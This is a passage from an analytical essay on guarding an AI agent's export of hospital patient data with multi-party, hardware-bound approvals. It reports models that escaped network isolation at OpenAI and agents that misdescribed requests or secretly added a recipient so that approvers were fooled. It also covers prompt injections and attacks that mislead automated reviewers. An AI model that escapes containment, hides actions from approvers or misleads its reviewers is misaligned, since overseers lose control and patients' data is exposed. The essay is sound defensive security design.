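Hardware helps where a route depends on a key, a cable or a switch that the hospital controls. If the agent already holds readable data, or a provider can copy it elsewhere, the hospital has to change where it keeps the data and who can read it.

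The hospital can hire testers to look for routes that the inventory missed, but if they find none, some may still exist. Anderson observed that when teams tested military computers, a failed attack didn't show whether the system was secure. The hospital should therefore compile the inventory from network diagrams, cloud bills and the database's list of accounts, and use tests to find what those records omit.

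### Isolation failures at OpenAI

Two incidents in 2026 show that a developer can wrongly believe an environment is isolated. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described work to strengthen containment at every stage of training. A month later, an agent in a training run reached an outside service. OpenAI acknowledged in a report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet.

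These admissions can't show how often isolation fails, because organisations whose isolation holds have no incident to report. The July models were also highly capable and ran with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity evaluations. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A hospital that buys a finished product may therefore face far fewer attempts. But the routes would still exist, and a hospital probably has fewer security engineers than OpenAI to find them.

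OpenAI responded with new network controls, designed so that one compromised program or supporting service could not give access to the internet by itself. Business Standard reported that after the September incident, the company added blocks at two independent layers. The work that followed the July incident caused significant costs and delays for the company's research.

If two barriers each failed one time in 100, and their failures were independent, both would fail one time in 10,000. Barriers that share an administrator, a supplier or a mistaken assumption can fail together much more often.

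### Default-deny networks and fewer tools

A defender of the gate can reply that the hospital can close routes without finding each one. A default-deny network blocks every connection except those on a list, and an agent with three tools has far fewer ways out than one with 20. Default-deny also makes mistakes easier to notice. If staff forget to permit a connection the hospital needs, something stops working and somebody complains, whereas a forgotten ban in a network that allows connections by default causes no visible problem.

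The reply is largely right. If the hospital permitted only the everyday line, the switchable line and a backup line, four readers and three lines would make 12 combinations, few enough for staff to check one by one. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to software. Their Weight Enclaves run only programs that have passed tests and carry an approved signature, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside them. Under the draft, AI models therefore run their experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network, where code can run without a full human review.

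The third premise is still unproven, because the hospital would have to show that no other route exists. Permitted connections can carry stolen data, and the rules must also cover the traffic that keeps a network running, such as routing and name lookups. A default-deny rule on the hospital's network doesn't restrict copying inside a cloud provider. Database administrators who need the full table for their work may also be able to take it without using an agent.

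The list of exceptions also tends to grow. Next year a department might install a reporting program with a login to the patient table and a connection to its supplier. The hospital would then have five readers and four ways out, or 20 combinations instead of 12, although nobody had changed the gate. The database should refuse any login that isn't in the inventory, so that leaving a program out causes a failed report instead of a new route around the gate.

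## What an approval must cover and show

The fourth premise is that each approval covers exactly what is sent. A bound approval ties an approver's signature to one manifest, and a trusted display prevents the agent from influencing what the approver reads before signing.

An approval must cover the data being exported, and the approvers must review the request on a display they can trust. If the approval doesn't cover the data, someone can switch the data afterwards, as a requester apparently could with AWS's approval token. If the approvers sign the manifest but the agent controls the screen, it can show them an extract on 500 patients while their keys sign a manifest for 2 million. The signatures are valid, so the gate releases the full table.

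The gate can verify the signatures and the hash, but not what was on the approvers' screens, because a signature doesn't record that. The display has to make different manifests look different. If the screen cuts off a list of columns after the twentieth, two manifests that differ only in the twenty-first column look identical.

### Amount and payee

European payment law already combines the two ideas in a requirement called dynamic linking. A plain one-time code proves only that the customer has the phone or token that produced it, so a thief who intercepts the code may be able to use it to approve a different payment. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it. The bank must also protect what the payer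 sees on screen from tampering at every stage, and it may accept each code only once.

A payroll file is the nearest thing in payments to a bulk export. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether one code for such a file had to be linked to every account number in it, which might number thousands. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* requires this link, and says that changing, adding or deleting a single account number must invalidate the code. It doesn't explain how a person would review thousands of account numbers.

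The rule does not specify a technology, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the code need not be computed on the payer's own device. But if a bank's server computes the code, whoever controls the server can produce one without the payer. The hospital avoids this risk because each approver signs with their own key.

An amount and a payee describe a payment almost completely, but a record count and a destination don't show what the exported records contain. Export approvers therefore have more to read than a payer does.

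### The Bybit theft

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit's protection resembled an export gate in that at least three people had to sign before money could leave the wallet, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers used hardware wallets, small devices that store a private key and sign with it internally.

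The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. They read its details in a web interface from another supplier, Safe. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported preliminary findings that attackers had used a Safe developer's compromised computer to propose a "disguised malicious transaction". The Bybit staff's signatures were valid and gave the attackers control of the wallet.

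Bybit (2025) reported that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a breach in Bybit's systems. Bybit had an interest in that conclusion, but Safe's account supports it and places the breach at Safe, against Safe's own interest. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published two days earlier, had blamed compromised devices on the signers' side. The security firm warned that it was partly extrapolating, and the forensic findings are better evidence.

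Accounts differ on whether the signers could have caught the deception. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which traced the stolen money, said in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers had approved without verifying the full details on their hardware wallets. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, admitted that he had not fully checked the details on his wallet, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. Trail of Bits put more emphasis on the devices, which did not show users the full meaning of what they were signing.

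Both explanations can be true, since people have little reason to study a screen they can't interpret. Practitioners call approving such a screen blind signing. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) compares the signing formats that cryptocurrency wallets use and finds that they vary in how much a person can understand. In the most basic format, the user signs arbitrary bytes. A device that shows only a 64-character hash meets the definition of a trusted display, but the approver learns nothing from it about the export.

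*Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) lists insufficient independent checks before approval among the organisational weaknesses behind the theft. Trail of Bits recommends running a separate verification program on another secure computer and comparing the hash it computes with the one shown on the hardware wallet. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that independent signers work out for themselves what the exact bytes would do, so they don't rely on a shared display.

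Bybit required at least three signatures, but the attackers had to corrupt only one interface. The hospital should therefore not have all five approvers read the manifest through one supplier's program. If it uses two programs, at least three of the five approvers will share one of them, which is enough for a quorum, so the gate also has to require a signature from at least one user of each program.

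### What a security key proves

A security key is a small device that a person plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to prove who they are. Most work with WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. A login takes four steps:

1. The website sends the browser a challenge, which is normally a fresh random number.
2. The browser gives the key a hash that covers the challenge and the website's address.
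3. The person touches the key and may also have to enter a PIN.
4. The key signs the hash, together with a marker that someone was present.

If the gate derives the challenge from the manifest's hash, the same four steps produce a bound approval. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes such a design, in which an approver signs the hash of either a specific action or a mandate limiting what an agent may do. Existing keys work without modification.

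The signature proves that this key signed this hash for this website while someone was present. It doesn't prove what that person read, because the key has no screen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that the approver sees whatever the web page shows. If an attacker controls the page, the approver can touch a genuine key and sign the wrong manifest.

A signing device with its own screen reduces this risk. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) requires one in its voting and wallet designs, because a tampered computer could otherwise show legitimate details while the device signed different ones. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) presents a protocol that shows the transaction on two devices, so an attacker has to compromise both. But if the user confirms without comparing the details, compromising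 the first device is enough, and user studies suggest people don't always compare.

In 2026 Yubico, which makes the YubiKey security key, announced a joint design with IBM and the identity company Auth0 for approving agents' actions (Gliddon, April 2026, *Yubico, IBM and Auth0 partner on human-in-the-loop agentic AI security*). IBM's agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether a person has to approve it. If so, Auth0 sends the approver a request through a separate channel, using the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard. The approver reads a short description, such as the amount and recipient of a transfer, and touches a YubiKey.

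Kaul, the IBM partner who co-wrote Yubico's account of the design, claims that the touch shows the approver is physically present and that nobody can replay the approval or manipulate it remotely. According to the account, the design also gives clear proof that a specific person authorised the action. The claims about presence and replay are plausible, since WebAuthn provides proof of presence and protection against replay when each challenge is fresh. Proving that the person authorised the action takes more than a touch, because somebody has to connect the touch to the right details.

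Kodathala and colleagues note that CIBA, as Auth0 deploys it for agents, issues a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The approver does not sign the details, which come from the system making the request. A hospital that used this design for exports would have good evidence that an approver was present, but it would have to trust Auth0's service and the requesting system to connect that approver to the right table. Yubico's account doesn't describe a trusted display, and its example involves one decision-maker, but the hospital needs three.

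Yubico's YubiKey 5.8 firmware could improve the binding. Yubico announced that it includes preview support for a WebAuthn extension that lets applications request digital signatures through a standard interface, and named AI approvals as a use. Yubico's FIPS-certified keys stay on version 5.7.4, so a hospital that needs certified keys can't use the preview yet, but it can still put the manifest's hash in an ordinary challenge. Either way, the hospital needs a trustworthy screen, such as a dedicated computer that runs only the display program and proves this by attestation.

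### The manifest for the university's request

In the running example, an approver objected to the names and home addresses, and the hospital removed them. Suppose that shortened each record from 4 kB to 3.9 kB. The new manifest might contain the following:

| Field | Example | What the approvers can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Patient table, copied Tuesday at 02:00 | Whether this is the right table |
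| Columns | All 44, by name and with a short profile | Whether the study needs each one |
| Count | 2,000,000 rows about 2,000,000 patients | Whether the study needs everyone |
| Size | 7.8 GB | Whether the file is larger than its rows explain |
| Destination | The university's registered name and public key | Whether the recipient is right |
| Purpose | The signed study agreement and its terms | Whether the request goes beyond the agreement |
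| Past exports | Largest to this university: 12,000 patients, 14 columns | Whether the request is unusual |
| Sample | 300 random rows | Whether the contents match the column names |
| Expiry | 48 hours, one transfer | Whether the approval lasts longer than necessary |
| Hash | 32 bytes | Nothing, but the gateway uses it to check the data |

The component that freezes the table should calculate the row count, size and column profiles from the frozen copy. The approvers can then check the numbers against each other. Two million rows of 3.9 kB make 7.8 GB, so a 12 GB file would contain something that isn't listed in the manifest.

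Column names can mislead, since a column called "notes" may contain the names and addresses that the hospital removed elsewhere. The display can also show how many different values each column has and how long they are. A column with 2 million different values in a table of 2 million patients can single out every patient, whatever the column is called. A combination of ordinary columns, such as postcode, sex and date of birth, can also identify many people, but figures for single columns don't reveal that.

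For the export's purpose, the manifest should refer to an agreement that staff registered before the agent made its request, because the purpose can't be calculated from the data and the agent's explanation is unverified. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype similarly lets an operator register a document's hash. If the agreement lists 40 columns and the request has 44, the display can show the four extra columns by name.

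The display should show the destination's name from the hospital's own directory, because an agent could supply a name that resembles the university's. The manifest also needs the university's public key, which determines who can read the data in the envelope encryption described earlier.

The comparison with past exports makes an unusual request stand out. This one covers about 167 times as many patients as the largest previous export to the university. But someone who makes each export slightly larger than the last can keep any one of them from looking unusual. The agreement is a better basis for comparison because its limits don't rise as the exports grow.

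### Freezing the data

The patient table changes all day. If the approvers signed a query, such as "all patients with diabetes", its results could change before the export. Staff might add patients, or an agent with permission to edit records could alter the rows after the third signature. The approvers therefore have to sign a snapshot, or fixed copy, of the results.

A single SHA-256 hash of the file is enough to detect a change, but a Merkle tree also lets the display check individual rows. For four rows, the component computes a hash of each, *h*₁ to *h*₄. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again:

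*R* = SHA-256( SHA-256(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ SHA-256(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) )

The Merkle root *R* replaces the file's hash in the manifest. Changing any row changes its hash, the hash of its pair, and the root, so the gateway's usual check before release still works.

For 2 million rows, the tree has 21 levels of pairing, since 2²¹ is about 2.1 million. To prove that one row belongs to the snapshot, the component supplies the 21 neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root, which total 672 bytes. The proofs for 300 rows take about 200 kB. The display can therefore confirm, without reading all 7.8 GB, that the sample comes from the data awaiting release. With only a plain hash, someone could show the approvers 300 harmless rows from a different file.

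The root doesn't show that the component copied the right table. If it froze the wrong one, the gateway would still release it. A snapshot also goes out of date. A patient who withdraws from the study on Wednesday is still in Tuesday's copy, so the component should check for withdrawals just before release. If it finds one, the hospital needs a new snapshot and three new signatures. A short expiry makes that less likely but gives the approvers less time.

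A standing grant, an approval given once that covers later transfers of the same kind, can't include the hash of data that doesn't exist yet, so it has to fix the destination and columns and set upper limits on the rest. Similarly, when a payer sets up a series of equal payments to the same payee, the European payment rule requires the bank to apply strong authentication only to the first payment and to any change in the series. A careless approval is riskier when it is a grant. In one simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, an approver who accepted some requests without reading them let through 30 percent of bad requests when approving each one separately, and 70 percent when able to issue grants.

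### What 300 rows can reveal

If a fraction *p* of the rows contains something it shouldn't, the chance that a random sample of *n* rows includes at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Bad rows among 2 million | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one |
|---|---|
| 200,000 (10%) | Almost certain |
| 20,000 (1%) | 95% |
| 2,000 (0.1%) | 26% |
| 200 (0.01%) | 3% |
| 1 | 0.015% |

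A sample of 300 rows is good at exposing a mistake that affects the whole table, such as a "notes" column full of names, but it can easily miss a small group of bad rows. If the sample is clean, the approvers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the rows are bad, but that could still be almost 20,000 rows. They would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of 200 bad rows.

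These figures also assume that the approvers recognise every bad row in the sample. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a 1 percent problem falls from 95 to 78 percent. At 3.9 kB each, 300 rows contain about as much text as 200,000 words, which would take about 13 hours to read. The display could divide the sample among the approvers or show only the columns that are hard to judge from their profiles, such as free text.

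Programs can search all 2 million rows for known patterns, including phone numbers and the identifiers of patients whose records always need approval. The sample is then needed only for problems that no rule covers. Some of the sample can also come from unusual rows, such as the longest. If 200 bad rows were all among the 2,000 longest, 100 rows drawn at random from that group would almost certainly include at least one.

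The component must choose the sample after fixing the root. Otherwise, whoever compiles the extract could keep bad rows out of the positions the approvers will see. The choice must also be final. Even when 1 percent of the rows are bad, about one sample in 20 contains none of them, so a requester who could redraw would eventually get such a sample. No sample can show whether the university will use the data as agreed, or whether ordinary-looking values conceal other information. Sampling also reduces patients' privacy, since the approvers see 300 patients' records that they might otherwise have no reason to read.

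### Tests with automated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured separately how much binding and a trusted display contribute. They list seven properties that an approval system for agents should have:

1. The agent can't produce or answer an approval itself.
2. The approver's signature covers the exact action that runs.
3. Each approval expires and works only once.
4. Trusted code generates the display from the action itself, apart from any text labelled as the agent's explanation, and different actions look different.
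5. Anyone with the approver's public key can verify the signature later.
6. A grant fixes every detail except those the approver left open within stated bounds.
7. The agent can't obtain approval by sending large numbers of requests.

One gateway built by researchers sends a card describing each action to the user's phone, where a passkey signs the action's hash. The gateway runs only its stored copy of the action. A program for checking security protocols verified that each approval is bound to one action and can be used only once. The proof of binding assumes that the approver decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the approver can register their key, and that the page displays the card accurately. Without any one of these assumptions, the program found a way to break the guarantee. The last assumption failed in the Bybit theft, where the page misrepresented what the signers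 were approving.

In simulations, changes made after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, and never succeeded against the gateway. This result follows almost directly from the design. Of the eight real agent frameworks whose binding the researchers could measure, four allowed the action to change after approval.

A test of the display used 15 language models from nine vendors as automated approvers, which some deployed agents already rely on. The models judged 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones. They refused 30 percent of the bad requests when shown only the agent's own description, and 98 percent when shown the trusted card. Every model improved with the card.

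The card also led the models to refuse 16 percent of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw the description. The researchers had used placeholders instead of real message text, and the models cited the placeholder as the reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent. The placeholders explain little of the improvement on bad requests, because the models would still have caught 92 percent even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. For the hospital, this suggests testing the manifest's layout on real past exports before relying on it.

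No people took part in the study, and the other approvers were simulations with assumed error rates, so it doesn't show how often a doctor or security officer would catch a bad export. In the simulations, when the agent misdescribed its request, 54 percent of bad requests succeeded against an approver who saw only the description, compared with 3 percent against one who compared the trusted card with the task. If the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the trusted card made no difference and 54 percent still succeeded. Removing the explanation cut that to 5 percent. The language models mostly ignored the explanation when they had the card, but the hospital has no evidence that its staff would do the same. Leaving the explanation out does little harm if the manifest refers to the study agreement.

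In the simulations, a fuller manifest also worked better than a short one. A display showing only the payee and amount let through 20 percent of bad requests, compared with 6 percent for the full card.

In the experiments, using a second device made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer performed the same as one on the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered grants. But the experiments never let an attacker control the computer's screen, which is when a separate device should matter most, so Kodathala and colleagues base their case for the phone on the proofs and on the risk of a compromised computer. Bybit's signers had separate devices when they were shown a false screen, but those devices didn't show the transaction's full meaning. If the hospital pays for a second device, it needs a screen large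 enough to show the manifest in words an approver can understand.

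## How many approvers, how independent, and how slow

The fifth premise is that the approvers judge well and independently. A clear manifest makes good judgement possible, but each approver will sometimes approve a request they should have refused. A quorum helps less when approvers make the same mistakes, and every extra approval adds delay.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose each approver wrongly accepts a bad request with probability 0.2, and their mistakes are independent. If two people must both approve, a bad request gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. More generally, if all *n* approvers look at the request and any *m* approvals are enough, the probability is

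*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *k* = *n*

where *q* is each person's error rate and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Under a 2-of-5 rule, *P* is 26 percent, which is worse than relying on one approver. Five people form ten pairs, and a bad request gets through if any one pair approves it. With these numbers of people, 2-of-5 beats a single approver only if each person's error rate is below about 13 percent.

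Mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose that in 10 percent of cases one deception, such as a forged study agreement, fools everyone at once. The probability becomes

*P*′ = 0.1 + 0.9 × *P*

and 2-of-2 rises from 4 to 13.6 percent.

The hospital also needs legitimate requests to go through. If each approver has a 70 percent chance of being reachable within an hour, a 2-of-2 request completes in that hour 49 percent of the time, and a 2-of-5 request 97 percent of the time.

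| Rule | Bad requests approved, independent mistakes | Bad requests approved, with a 10% shared deception | Good requests completed within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 28% | 70% |
| 2-of-2 | 4% | 13.6% | 49% |
| 2-of-5 | 26% | 34% | 97% |
| 3-of-5 | 5.8% | 15% | 84% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.7% | 11% | 53% |

The hospital's 3-of-5 rule is a reasonable compromise because it is almost as strict as 2-of-2 and much faster. Moving to 4-of-5 would remove most independent mistakes, but the shared deception would still succeed one time in ten, no matter how many approvers the hospital added. Halving the chance of a shared deception would lower the 2-of-2 figure from 13.6 to 8.8 percent, while adding a third required approver would lower it only to 10.7 percent.

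These figures are for one attempt. If an agent could submit ten different bad requests and the approvers judged each one afresh, at least one would get through a 3-of-5 quorum about 45 percent of the time.

### What a veto changes

Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three approvers can release the data even if the other two refuse. If all five must review the request and a single refusal blocks it, a bad request gets through only when all five accept it. If their mistakes are independent, that happens for about three in 10,000 bad requests.

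If all five approvers must agree, and each independently refuses 5 percent of legitimate requests by mistake, 23 percent of the hospital's legitimate exports will be blocked. A single approver with a grudge could also stop every study. A blocked export is easier to fix than a leaked table because the hospital can resubmit the request, but staff who lose nearly a quarter of their requests will look for a way around the approval process.

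A veto also works only if the gate waits. If the gate releases the data as soon as the third approval arrives, a sceptical fourth approver may open the request too late. The hospital could hold approved exports for four hours so that the others can object. It could also let one refusal suspend a request and require a second to reject it. The other approvers would see the first person's reason only after they had voted.

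### How often people approve out of habit

The assumed error rate of 20 percent may be too low. The best recent measurements come from coding agents, which ask their users to approve commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. The figure was 97 percent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

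A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI also approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. A better test is to give people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

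Anthropic published these figures to support an automated alternative that it sells, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. The result is still a serious warning for the gate. If each of the hospital's approvers accepted 86 percent of bad requests, a 3-of-5 quorum would let through 98 percent of them, more than a single approver would. A majority rule makes the members' usual decision more likely, so it helps only when each member is right more than half the time.

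Export approvers may do better than these testers. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans are rarer and take longer to read, and a request to export 2 million records is more like a plan than like one in a long series of routine commands. But users may reject plans merely because they want a different approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

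Other work helps explain why people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. For instance, a user who approves a short command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

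As people gain experience with an agent, they may become less willing to approve each step but still pay attention. According to The Decoder's summary of an Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often. Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary is a sensible way to supervise code changes that the user can undo, but not data exports.

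The hospital's approvers should also see very few bad exports, and people who search for rare targets tend to miss them, as researchers have found in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Airports respond by inserting false images of weapons into the scans. The hospital could similarly plant a bad request every few weeks and record who refuses it. The planted manifest should refer to a harmless file, so that a wrong approval releases nothing. Fifty tests of one approver, which would take about two years at one a fortnight, would give the hospital a measured error rate to replace the assumed 20 percent.

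### Whether a second reviewer relaxes

A person who knows that someone else will check may check less carefully, which psychologists call social loafing. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses at a paediatric hospital give 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check. The nurses almost always complied, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose before asking for agreement.

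Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between mandatory double-checking and fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked voluntarily, but those checks may have involved nurses who were already more careful, or doses that had made someone suspicious. The study observed ordinary work and did not assign the checks at random, so it can't rule out that double-checking helps. It does show that a hospital can comply almost fully with a two-person rule while the two people almost never check independently.

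Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, more directly tested the effect of sharing information. In two laboratory experiments, people searched images for rare targets, a task designed to resemble breast cancer screening. Each experiment had about 20 people working alone and 40 working in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. There was no sign of loafing when the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, but those who could see them spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

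The results support having several approvers, provided they decide separately. The hospital's display should hide earlier votes until each approver has committed to a decision. It should not show that a request has two approvals and needs one more, because the third approver would then know that colleagues found nothing wrong and that everyone is waiting. With hidden votes, the hospital should expect some extra refusals of good requests, because the pairs in the experiment without shared marks also raised more false alarms than people working alone.

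Even a well-designed check can fail under time pressure. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to double-checking. Export approvers with other full-time jobs would face the same conditions, so the hospital should reserve time for them to review requests.

### What makes approvers independent

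Five approvers can amount to one person's judgement. The hospital can look for anything that would change several of their votes at once, and then arrange for the approvers not to share it.

A doctor can judge whether the study needs every patient, and a security officer can judge whether the destination is right. If only the security officer would recognise a false address, the plain 3-of-5 rule gives no protection, because the other four can approve the export without that officer. Requiring one approval from each role would reduce the chance of accepting a false address to 20 percent, the security officer's own error rate. The hospital would then have to wait for one person, who is available within an hour only 70 percent of the time. A second security officer would raise that to 91 percent, but if either could approve, only one would have to miss the false address, and the chance of accepting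 it would rise to 36 percent.

Separate phones don't help if one administrator can reset all of them, so the approvers should register their keys through different people. They also need separate software for reading the manifest, as the Bybit theft showed.

Two doctors who report to the director of the research project may find it hard to refuse the project's export. At least one approver in every quorum should have a manager with no stake in the outcome. The hospital should also protect approvers who refuse, since someone who expects trouble for refusing will probably approve.

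If all five approvers rely on the same summary of the study agreement, a mistake in it misleads all five. One approver could read the signed agreement itself, and another could call the university on a number from the hospital's own records. Both checks take longer than five minutes, but they can expose a forgery that looks genuine on screen.

Approvers who collude deliberately give up their independence. A dishonest employee who needs two helpers under a 3-of-5 rule can choose whom to ask, and the gate accepts a bribed signature just as it accepts an honest one. If each approver independently had a 5 percent chance of going along with a theft, a pool of five would contain at least two willing people, enough for a 2-of-5 rule, 2.3 percent of the time, and at least three only 0.12 percent of the time. The true figures could be much higher, because someone planning a theft would approach friends.

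The gate should never count a requester's approval of their own export. It can also make collusion harder by choosing three of the five approvers at random for each request. Even if three were corrupt, the gate would pick exactly those three only one time in ten. This makes approval slower, because all three chosen people have to respond, which happens within an hour only 34 percent of the time. The gate must also not let the requester cancel and resubmit until it picks the approvers they want.

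### AWS Multi-party approval

Amazon already runs a service that requires several people to approve sensitive cloud operations. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, an approval team has three to 20 members, and the customer sets how many of them must approve a request, with a minimum of two. Everyone invited must accept before the team becomes active. After that, the team must approve any change to its membership or approval threshold.

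Those limits allow some poor choices. If each member wrongly approves 20 percent of bad requests, a 2-of-3 team would approve 10 percent of them, and a 2-of-20 team would approve 93 percent if all 20 members reviewed each one. A customer might choose such a large team to make sure somebody always answers, without realising how much it weakens the check.

AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* sets out what happens to a request:

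1. Someone with permission to perform a protected operation tries to do so. AWS holds the operation and emails the approvers.
2. Each approver opens a web portal, which shows who made the request, the operation, the account, the time and any comments from the requester. They approve or reject it.
3. As soon as enough people have approved, AWS performs the operation automatically, without waiting for the remaining votes.
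4. If the team hasn't reached the threshold within 24 hours, the request fails. AWS counts silence as a refusal.

AWS checks the requester's own permission when the request arrives and again when the operation runs, so an approval can't give an agent a right it didn't have. The page doesn't state whether one rejection would stop a request that later gets enough approvals. Even if a rejection would stop it, the automatic release would leave slower approvers no time to object. AWS also doesn't email the approvers about the outcome, although they can look it up in the portal.

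In February 2026, AWS began emailing a one-time six-digit code to each voting approver, who has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it (AWS, 2026). Before this, a single administrator of the customer's identity system could reset approvers' logins and cast enough votes as them to form a quorum. The code prevents this as long as the administrator can't read the approvers' email. It offers much less protection if the same person runs the hospital's identity and email systems.

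A month later, AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test approvals. An administrator can start one to see which approvers still respond, and AWS recommends doing so every 90 days. The test identifies people who have left or stopped reading their messages, but it does not measure judgement, because a person who approves everything will pass.

Amazon's service shows that it is practical to require a quorum, let requests expire after a fixed time, and refuse them by default, and AWS charges nothing extra for it. The hospital couldn't simply use it as an export gate, because it covers only a predefined list of AWS operations and its approvers vote through a web portal rather than signing a manifest that hardware checks.

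### Language models as additional approvers

A language model can read every request at once and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent, and its rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, a separate reviewing agent denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its task, and 99.3 percent of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data.

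The results on real behaviour are worse. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and its reviewer missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. The review of an export request could fail in the same way. A study agreement for diabetic patients is real evidence of consent, but a model might treat it as permission to send the whole table.

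Attackers can also target the reviewer. In tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say that this reviewer doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because the model can write a request that looks harmless. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer on artificial attack cases that included data theft. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

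A panel of several models would be safer than one if their mistakes were independent, but some evidence suggests they aren't. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent secretly copied an outside address on an email and left this out of its description. All 15 models in the study approved the email when they saw only that description. Their 15 votes gave no more protection than one because they all lacked the same fact. When a trusted card listed the address, all 15 refused the email.

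Human and model mistakes may overlap too. Anthropic's reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of these (about 5 percent), compared with about 15 percent of the commands the reviewer blocked. The numbers are small, but a request subtle enough to fool the model seems more likely than usual to fool a person. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore make a mixed panel look better than it is.

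The hospital can get most of the benefit by allowing a model to object but not to approve. A model could read the full manifest, stop a suspicious request and give its reasons to the security officer, while the gate still required three human signatures. If the model failed, the hospital would still have its human quorum. If the model counted as one of the three, an attacker would need to fool only two people and a program, and could practise against the program in private.

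Software makers already set similar limits. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to working systems. A Microsoft design that Kodathala and colleagues tested accepts a language model's advice but doesn't let that advice satisfy a stage that requires a person. AWS advises customers to use fixed rules as the authority on how risky a request is, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a model that reads it.

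A model's objections also take up staff time, but at four exports a month the hospital would hardly notice if the model wrongly stopped one good export in 50. If the approvers came to trust the model, they might read less carefully, as Cymek's second inspectors searched for less time when they could see someone else's marks. The display should therefore show the model's opinion only after each person has voted, unless the model has stopped the request.

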